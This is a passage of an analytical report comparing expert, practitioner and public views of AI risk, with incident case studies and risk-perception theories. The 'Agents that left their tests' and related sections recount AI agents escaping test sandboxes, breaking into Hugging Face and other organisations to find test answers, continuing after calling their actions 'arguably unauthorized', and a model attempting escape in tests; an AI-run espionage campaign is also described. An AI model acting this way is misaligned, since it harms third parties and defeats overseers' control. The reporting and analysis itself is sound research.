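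The practitioners are more sceptical that AI will cause extinction than AI researchers or AI-risk specialists are, and their answers are closer to those of superforecasters. This is surprising because they expect rapid progress. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, a decade before the date by which the researchers in Grace's survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task. The practitioners answered about 18 months later and used a different definition, so the real gap may be smaller.

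National security practitioners resemble technologists more than the public in their hopes for AI. When asked what it could offer humanity, more than half mentioned health and over a quarter mentioned material abundance or relief from labour. Much of the public, by contrast, equates less work with lost jobs. A few practitioners added that society had not worked out how people would live without work.

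National security practitioners differ most from academic researchers on rivalry between states. Company leaders are closer to the officials. Amodei, for example, wants to slow AI development while preserving America's lead. The experts in the MIT Delphi study also worried about rivalry, but they feared that a race would make AI less safe, whereas the Pentagon mainly fears losing the race.

Some of what officials believe about AI probably comes from the companies that make it. Many respondents said that the government lacks the expertise to judge those companies' claims, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they fear relying on the companies could let the industry shape its own regulation. Agreement between practitioners and technologists about a danger may therefore be weaker evidence than if each group had studied the systems independently.

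## Recorded incidents compared with what each group feared

The survey of national security practitioners closed on 15 July 2026. The next day Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system had broken into its computers. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that the recent cases of lost control had all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. The break-in actually began before the survey closed, but hardly anyone outside Hugging Face knew about it. Any comparison between fears and events has this problem, because it can include only incidents that someone has noticed and announced.

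### Espionage and fraud

Practitioners, researchers and the public all rank misuse above loss of control, and many cases of misuse are on record. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have stolen secret information that was actually public.

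Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also corrected its account a day later. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the AI had made thousands in total, often several per second. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which spies misuse its own product. In a Gallup poll that year, most Americans said such attacks on the United States were likely within 20 years. If any of the targets were American, that prediction came true almost immediately, though the attack was a mild one of its kind.

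Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 codes like the one that identifies the Chinese group. The number partly reflects how hard Anthropic was looking for such groups.

Fraud is easier to measure in money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre and 4 percent of the losses. People aged 60 and over made 14 percent of the AI complaints but suffered 39 percent of the AI-related losses.

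| Type of crime | AI-related losses reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fake investments | $632.0 million |
| Business email fraud | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical support | $19.5 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19.0 million |
| Malware | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | $0 |

Victims lost most of the money to fake investments. Fraudsters running these schemes use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once or to imitate celebrities. Victims lost a little over $5 million to calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, which the invented teacher in the first section worried about.

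These figures are probably too low, because they include only cases in which the victim realised that AI was involved. The FBI infers that many victims don't realise this, since investment fraud of all kinds cost over $8 billion. The gap between that total and the reported AI losses doesn't prove this on its own, because many fraudsters still don't use AI. The figures also can't show a trend, because this was the first FBI internet crime report with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

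The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud, cryptocurrency fraud and all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied one multiplier throughout. That multiplier allows for victims who never file a complaint, but not for those who didn't realize AI was involved. Even $6.3 billion is far below the $100 billion that forecasters on the LEAP panel were told to count as a major harm.

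### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, the best public evidence about what AI adds comes from an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, had the use of a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet, and the other half could use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants any biology, so they had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

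Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps. With only nine successes, it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, which is inside that range. Although they clearly misjudged how hard the work is, their estimate of how much AI helps may have been roughly right.

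In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. Those tasks were all done on a computer, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the laboratory trial. AI seems to be much better at supplying knowledge than hands-on skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial said that YouTube had helped them most.

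This supports the practitioners who wrote that growing and spreading a pathogen matters more than designing one, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. Neither study tested a trained biologist with bad intentions, and developers have since released much more capable models.

### Agents that left their tests

The best-known cases of unintended behaviour came from tests of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers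 and copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Unlike the factory owner in Wiener's example, who got his bottles, the agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer they needed, but they misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test and kept going, which did not improve their scores.

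Anthropic then searched 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* says Anthropic had misconfigured the test environments, which let the models reach the internet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company had used AI for the search, which missed a fourth incident from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

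According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported further cases in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. These cases are useful because a government body with no product to defend reported them.

More cases came out over the following weeks, most of them minor. OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site, and ITPro compares these messages to spam. Among the more serious cases, Asianet Newsable lists 53 leaked images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website.

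None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because people did stop the agents. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, and its security staff began shutting the tests down more than two months later, on 19 July. The outcome is consistent with the Aachen experts' view that AI was unlikely to escape human control within ten years.

The recorded incidents were closer to the technologists' examples than to the fears in polls or films. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described a hypothetical cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Agents that cheat on a test have the same fault, but they can do far more damage.

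### A malfunction that was also a cyberattack

For five days, everybody classed the Hugging Face case as a cyberattack by an unknown party, and Hugging Face reported it to the police. OpenAI then explained that its own test had gone wrong, and the case was reclassified as a malfunction. Hugging Face's engineers had to replace the same credentials and rebuild the same machines whether an attacker or a faulty test was to blame.

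The July 2026 incident is confusing partly because OpenAI had told the models to attack something, and they did it well but attacked the wrong target. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the victims and an AI did most of the work, so the intent a prosecutor looks for is clear. Intent is hard to find in the July case because people set a test and the AI chose the victim. The software developer Simon Willison files that case on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks" (Willison (2026)).

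The distinction still matters for prevention. Sanctions and arrests may deter a spy, but they don't affect an agent that is trying to pass a test. Isolating tests better could help contain such an agent, though it wouldn't stop a spy who runs his own copy of a model.

### How each group described the break-in

As facts about the Hugging Face breach came out, press coverage shifted the blame over five weeks from an unknown agent to an OpenAI model, and then to OpenAI itself. Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July and *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) the next day. By 26 August it had published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

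Technologists mostly wrote about the agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and added that other developers' models would soon be as capable. That may well be true, but it also presents one company's failure as a problem everyone shares. Hugging Face was forgiving. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that its chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and one of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further and wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking. OpenAI's own extracts make that doubtful, since one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then continued.

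Outside academics disagreed about the incident. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist in Amsterdam, objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting alone deflected some of the blame from the company. Bender and Gebru had made much the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023. Shea-Blymyer and Cools both have a point, because OpenAI's staff chose the conditions but no person chose Hugging Face as the target.

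At first, security professionals and officials described the Hugging Face incident as an attack. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, did so in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written by corporate security chiefs, stressed that "no human directed the attack". By November, officials in California were blaming people. The state sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). In the state's allegation, "lost control" must include cases where staff later regained control.

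Members of the public left less of a record, apart from the polls that followed. One reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another thought it was *Terminator 3*.

### Jobs and false information

Societal disruption rarely produces an event with a clear date. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but economists still disagree about them.

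*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used the records of a large American payroll company. It found that since generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent.

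Both findings could be right, since an average over all ages can hide a fall among beginners, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Sceptics also point out that interest rates rose around the time ChatGPT appeared, and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young programmers even if AI had no effect.

So far, this evidence fits American workers' fears for their own jobs, which have barely changed since 2023, better than the growing expectation that jobs will disappear across the country. But that expectation is about the next twenty years, so it is too early to tell whether it is right.

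People have used AI to make a lot of false information, but it is much less clear whether this changes what people believe or how they vote. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They also argue that AI is a normal technology, so one would expect them to look for this result, but nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a major election that year.

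Chatbots also repeat false claims by mistake. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 percent of its tests in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard asks about falsehoods already in circulation, sometimes with leading questions, so the rate for ordinary questions is presumably lower. Most of the AI researchers in Grace's fourth survey were seriously concerned about false information. There is strong evidence that AI produces it, but still little evidence that it has caused serious harm.

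### What incident databases leave out

An incident database collects reports of harm from AI so that researchers can look for patterns. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs one that draws on news stories. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is its entry for the July case. The entry has an AI-written summary and a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. It is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so anyone who used it to count attacks and malfunctions would be relying on an account that was about to change.

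A database built on news stories also reflects what journalists choose to cover. It will include an AI agent that breaks into a famous company but not a graduate who never gets an interview. It also leaves out spies and fraudsters who go undetected.

Even the companies that hold the logs don't agree on what to count as an incident. Anthropic reported four incidents, and California alleges at least 80 against OpenAI alone. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands. OpenAI told ITPro that there is no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour.

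The largest of these numbers is hard to interpret without knowing the total number of runs. Companies can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, as Asianet Newsable points out, and some of the incidents happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of one set of runs, but in that set escape was the only way to finish the task.

No database counts the uses of AI that harm nobody, so incident counts alone can't show whether the risk per use is rising or falling. If incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, the number of incidents per use would fall by a third.

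Better incident counts would still be little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that each year carries the same chance *p* of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The chance of four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, is (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5 percent for any *p* up to about 53 percent. By the usual statistical standard, then, four years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual risk of one in two. LEAP's median expert gave such a catastrophe a 5 percent chance by 2050 if progress is rapid, or about 0.2 percent a year. Ruling that out would take some 1,400 years without a catastrophe, and the calculation assumes that AI stays equally dangerous throughout, which nobody expects.

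A bad record is almost as hard to interpret. The July break-in might be the first of a series that gets worse as agents become more capable, or it might frighten companies into isolating their tests properly. Historians similarly still disagree about whether the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War prove that the world was lucky or that the checks worked.

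## Why the groups differ: theories and experiments

The record of AI incidents is too short to show which group judges the danger more accurately, and it can't explain why the groups disagree. Psychologists and sociologists have studied similar disagreements about reactors, chemicals and missiles since the 1970s, mostly to learn why the public fears a technology more than experts do. A theory of the disagreement about AI must also explain why experts and the public are about equally worried about several harms, why the public expects far fewer benefits, and why the experts on the LEAP panel gave a major AI disaster almost twice the probability that the public did.

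### Lack of knowledge

The simplest explanation is that people fear what they don't understand. If so, people who learn about AI should worry less, and well-informed members of the public should have concerns similar to those of experts. O'Donovan and colleagues think research on earlier technologies has discredited this idea, but some AI researchers still hold it. Researchers in universities and companies were about equally likely to tell the London team that most people don't understand AI's risks, and that computer scientists understand them best.

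The studies that Brauner and colleagues review have mixed results on whether people who know more about AI see less risk in it. In a 2020 comparison by Crockett and colleagues, computer science students seemed to trust AI more and see less risk in it than the general public. But in a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Field likewise found that AI experts who knew the vocabulary of safety research worried somewhat more than those who didn't.

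These results can be reconciled because people can know different things about AI. A student who has trained a program to recognise handwriting knows that it only does arithmetic and has no wishes of its own. Somebody who has read Bostrom knows an argument for why a machine might resist being switched off. The first kind of knowledge probably makes AI look like ordinary software and the second makes it look dangerous, so the results of a survey that measures only how much people know will depend on which kind its respondents have.

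Educated people aren't always more worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Seventy percent of American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The students may have been better informed, but they were also younger than most voters and were polled later, and either difference could have affected the result.

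### Expertise, age and sex

In most comparisons of experts with the public, it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effects of age, sex and education. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing studies that compared how experts and lay people judge risks. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. Where the groups did seem to differ, the experts usually also differed from the public in age, sex or education, all of which are associated with differences in risk judgement.

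*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. In that study, 93 percent of the experts were men, compared with 63 percent of the lay people. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88 percent of them were highly educated, compared with 41 percent of the lay people. Men tend to rate risks lower than women do, so the experts might have rated the risk lower even without their expertise.

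Thomson and colleagues therefore chose two groups much more alike. They asked 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots and 28 trainees to rate the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. All were men who had attended the same military academy, though the pilots were about eleven years older. The trainees rated five incidents significantly higher than the pilots did, including lightning strikes (69 versus 49) and electrical failures (50 versus 30). The pilots' ratings also corresponded more closely to how often each incident happened.

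So expertise can matter even among people of the same sex and education. Expertise also seems to make judgements more varied. The pilots' average ratings ran from 30 to 81, and the trainees' from 46 to 82. The Aachen experts' scores for AI also varied more than the public's. Pilots with more flying hours were more willing to take risks in imagined emergencies, which Thomson and colleagues think may be a sign of overconfidence.

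Thomson and colleagues cite a rule that Fergus Bolger and George Wright proposed in 1994, that experts judge well when the question resembles their daily work and they can learn from reliable feedback. Where neither is true, there's no reason to expect them to do better than beginners. Turkish army helicopter pilots get such feedback. Crashes are rare, but the army investigates each one and every pilot hears the result, and the chance of a hydraulic failure stays much the same for years. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of extinction has never had feedback on that kind of estimate, and AI systems change every few months. The same researcher should be much better at judging how often a chatbot will invent a fact.

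Very few of the early studies checked whether experts were right. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found only one earlier test of how accurately experts and lay people judged the size of risks, and it used a mixed group of 15 experts. In the paper's own test, insurance underwriters did only modestly better than university students, and both groups had similar biases.

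None of the AI comparisons fully separates expertise from other differences between the groups. In the Aachen study, 78 percent of the experts were men, compared with 48 percent of the public. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and the experts answered in English while the public answered in German. In the London survey, 81 percent of the researchers were men and 93 percent had a graduate degree.

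However, sex alone is unlikely to explain the Aachen result. The public's average score for perceived risk was 15.4 points higher than the experts', and the share of men was about 30 percentage points higher among the experts. For sex to explain the whole gap, women would have to score about 50 points higher than men (15.4 ÷ 0.305), over three times the gap itself. In Pew's survey, too, male experts were far more optimistic than men in the public. Age and education could still account for some of the gap.

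Experts chosen to match the general public demographically would no longer resemble AI researchers, who are mostly young, male and highly educated.

### Dread and the unknown

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people how large each risk was and also what it was like, for example whether people chose to run it, whether it was new, and whether it could kill many people at once. This approach became known as the psychometric model. The answers fell into two main groups. A "dread" risk is one that people can't control, don't choose, and think could cause a catastrophe. An "unknown" risk is new, hard to observe, slow to do its damage and poorly understood by scientists. The more lay people dreaded something, the riskier they rated it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

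In their best-known study, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students and 15 professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky.

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

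The experts' rankings followed the number of people each thing killed in a year. The League members and students ranked nuclear power first, even though they estimated that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They did so because they thought a disastrous year might be enormously worse. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but patients agree to have them and expect to benefit.

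The same reasoning could explain why the public worries more about AI than experts do but gives a major disaster a lower probability. People who judge a risk by how bad its worst year could be can fear a disaster even if they don't expect it to happen.

The model is less accurate about which AI risks frighten people most. It implies that people would fear an unstoppable AI most, because such an AI would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic. In YouGov's poll, however, far more Americans were very concerned about deepfakes than about the end of the human race. The Aachen results fit the model slightly better, because the public saw more risk than the experts did in AI escaping human control and less in criminal misuse, though both differences could be due to chance.

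Brauner and colleagues based their questions on the psychometric model but did not ask how dreaded or unfamiliar each development was, so they can't test the model's main claim. They can test a related finding by Slovic and Ali Alhakami, who found in 1994 that people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe, even though many useful things are dangerous. Perhaps both judgements come from a general feeling of liking or disliking the technology.

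Among the Aachen public, people who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with only −0.30 among the experts. Perceived risk therefore accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in perceived benefit among the public, but 9 percent among experts. Experts seem better able, or more willing, to see AI as useful and dangerous at once. This helps explain why there were twice as many ambivalent people among the scientists Bao surveyed as among the public, and why the two groups differ so much over AI's benefits.

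The experts still showed some wishful thinking. Those who saw more benefit in the imagined AI futures also tended to think them more likely (a correlation of 0.40), but the risk they saw was not clearly related to how likely they thought those futures were.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied how engineers estimate the accuracy of nuclear missiles, proposed in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that confidence is highest among a technology's committed users, rather than simply rising as people get closer to the technology. The engineers who produce a figure for a missile's accuracy are fairly uncertain about it because they know how many doubtful assumptions went into it. The officers and officials who rely on the figure without having produced it are much more certain, and they are at the bottom of the trough on a graph of uncertainty. People who distrust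 the institution, or who favour a rival technology, are also uncertain.

If this holds for AI, engineers at frontier companies should be less sure about their systems than the managers and officials who buy them. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier fit this pattern, and so does the Pentagon's preference for speed. But the national security practitioners in the 2026 survey, who were also one step away from the technology, took the risk of losing control seriously.

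O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey supports a version of MacKenzie's idea, in which the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their evidence is mainly that researchers gave a wide range of answers, but that doesn't show how sure each researcher was. Ten researchers could disagree completely while each was sure of being right. Members of the public chose "don't know" about training data five times as often as researchers did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distance from the research made people more certain, though people may say "don't know" because they have never considered the question.

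Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found two problems with the trough that also apply to AI. First, producers and users are hard to tell apart. An engineer at Anthropic who uses Claude to write code for the next Claude is both, and so is a professor who adapts a company's model for medical research. Second, producers don't always know their systems' faults best. Some climate modellers were worse at spotting their models' shortcomings than outside scientists who used them. Similarly, in July 2026 Hugging Face noticed a break-in on its computers before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

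### Interest and trust

People who profit from a technology have a reason to think it is safe. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Slovic later summarised that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign. All were trained in the same science, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference.

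For AI, this explanation predicts that company researchers will be calmer than academics, and they are, but only slightly. Among the experts Pew surveyed, those in companies trusted the industry considerably more than those in universities did, and researchers in firms were more likely to tell the London team that the public worries too much. But the two groups held similar views on whether companies should need permission to use people's work as training data, even though such a rule would cost firms a lot of money. In Field's small survey, industry and academic respondents were also much closer to each other than either group was to AI safety researchers.

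Safety researchers also have a financial interest, since their funding depends on other people believing in the danger. It is also unclear whether working in AI changes people's opinions or whether people choose jobs that fit the opinions they already hold. A computer scientist who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may turn down an offer from OpenAI, or accept it in the hope of making the work safer. Kestin and Soares suggest that such career choices could lower AI researchers' estimates of the risk as a group.

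Trust matters because most people can't inspect an AI system, so their opinion of it depends on what they think of the companies and regulators responsible. Brauner and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which knowledge reduced perceived risk by increasing people's trust. The same knowledge might increase perceived risk when the company turns out to have missed warnings for two months.

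### Different things to lose

Experts and the public may disagree about a technology even when they understand it equally well, because it threatens different things that they value. A 2007 study of nanotechnology by Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 lay people with 46 experts and found that differences in knowledge couldn't fully explain their disagreement, some of which reflected differences in values.

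Responses from AI researchers give this explanation some support. In the London survey, 8 percent of the women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of the men, and women agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The women worked in the same profession as the men but were more likely to have been disadvantaged by a biased decision.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers' views on accuracy and explanation with those of the British public. The two can conflict, because a more accurate system may be unable to explain its decisions. Researchers were less concerned than the public about explanations, perhaps because they know how hard explanations are to produce. But researchers also usually think about a system from its designer's point of view, while members of the public are more likely to imagine being refused a loan.

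If exposure matters, experts and the public should disagree less about dangers they both face. Brauner and colleagues note that experts and residents of high-risk areas often agree fairly well about hurricanes. With AI, the groups agree most about false information, which both encounter. They disagree most about jobs and benefits, where an AI researcher can expect a higher salary but a translator might lose her livelihood. This pattern fits the exposure theory better than the dread theory.

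Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from tests of campaign messages. They report that public concern rises in response to messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, but that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting engagement. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they know about persuasion but also have a professional interest in finding messages that work.

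### Reading about extinction

The theories also predict how people respond to new information. Critics of the pause letter thought that stories about extinction would draw concern away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

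In the first experiment, reading about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Ratings of immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, although they should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity. They rose perhaps because one frightening story made AI in general seem more threatening. The rise in the third experiment was smaller and no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. One result in the second experiment favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same correction. This effect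 disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts this finding but objects that Hoes announced it with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom". If that phrase reveals a bias, her results went against it, which makes them slightly more convincing.

The experiments measured people's ratings a few minutes after they read headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of news coverage, or whether politicians with limited time would neglect discrimination. But the public's greater concern about immediate harms persisted in every group, so it probably doesn't depend on which warnings people read last.

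### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

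About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. The median exaggerates the change, as it did in Grace's surveys, because people chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide. Most people (61 percent) didn't change their answer.

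The table groups the results by how much people said they had already heard about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

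The newcomers became more worried, though they should have become calmer if people feared AI because they hadn't heard the arguments. They also gained the most confidence in their answers. But they had listened mainly to one side, and they might have moved just as far in the other direction if LeCun had given the talk. The decline among the experts came from two people, which is too few to mean much.

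Before the talk, newcomers were about as worried as people who knew the subject well. This is weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference, because the book's title probably affected who came. People who knew little about AI and weren't worried had little reason to attend a talk arguing that everyone would die.

There was also no control group, and people who have listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these weaknesses. The result is still useful to compare with the 2022 forecasting tournament, where months of argument hardly changed the views of people who already held firm ones. Field's short texts didn't clearly change experts' opinions either. Arguments about AI seem to have most effect on people who haven't heard them before, a group that includes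 much of the public but few technologists.

### Wording and deliberation

Small changes in a question can change people's answers more than an hour of argument does, as happened when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of a percentage. Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, but changed their questions between experiments after realising that the answers might mix up likelihood and severity. When they asked about the two separately, people thought existential disasters much less likely than immediate harms but gave both about the same score for impact. People probably give any serious harm a high number out of ten, which leaves no room on the scale for something a million times worse, so the similar scores don't necessarily mean that respondents thought human extinction would matter only as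 much as biased software. A poll will therefore show people about equally worried about extinction and bias if it asks only about impact, but much more worried about bias if it asks about likelihood.

A deliberative poll could avoid several weaknesses of the Harvard study. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part. In October 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It was about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should remember past conversations or act like humans, so it provides little evidence about security risks.

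Citizens' assemblies are small and usually end in recommendations. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to advise on the EU's approach to AI. Their recommendations show what people can agree on after discussion, but with 60 people and no control group, an assembly can't measure how much opinion has changed or why.

### Data that would separate the explanations

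Lack of knowledge is the weakest of the five explanations, because learning about AI makes some people more worried and others less. Exposure explains the disagreement about jobs and benefits well, and the psychometric model explains why the public can be more concerned even when it gives lower probabilities. Interest seems to have a modest effect, and there is too little evidence to judge the certainty trough.

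Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from comparing AI researchers only with the general public. A survey could also include chemists and civil engineers of the same age, sex and education as the AI researchers. If these groups answered like AI researchers, the gap would have more to do with being a well-paid scientist or engineer than with understanding AI, but expertise or interest in AI would be the better explanation if they answered like the public.

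Researchers would need to follow people through job changes to separate the effects of expertise from those of self-interest. If a professor joins an AI company and becomes less worried without learning anything new about the risks, her employer has probably influenced her. If she was already less worried than her colleagues before she left, her opinion may have influenced her choice of job.

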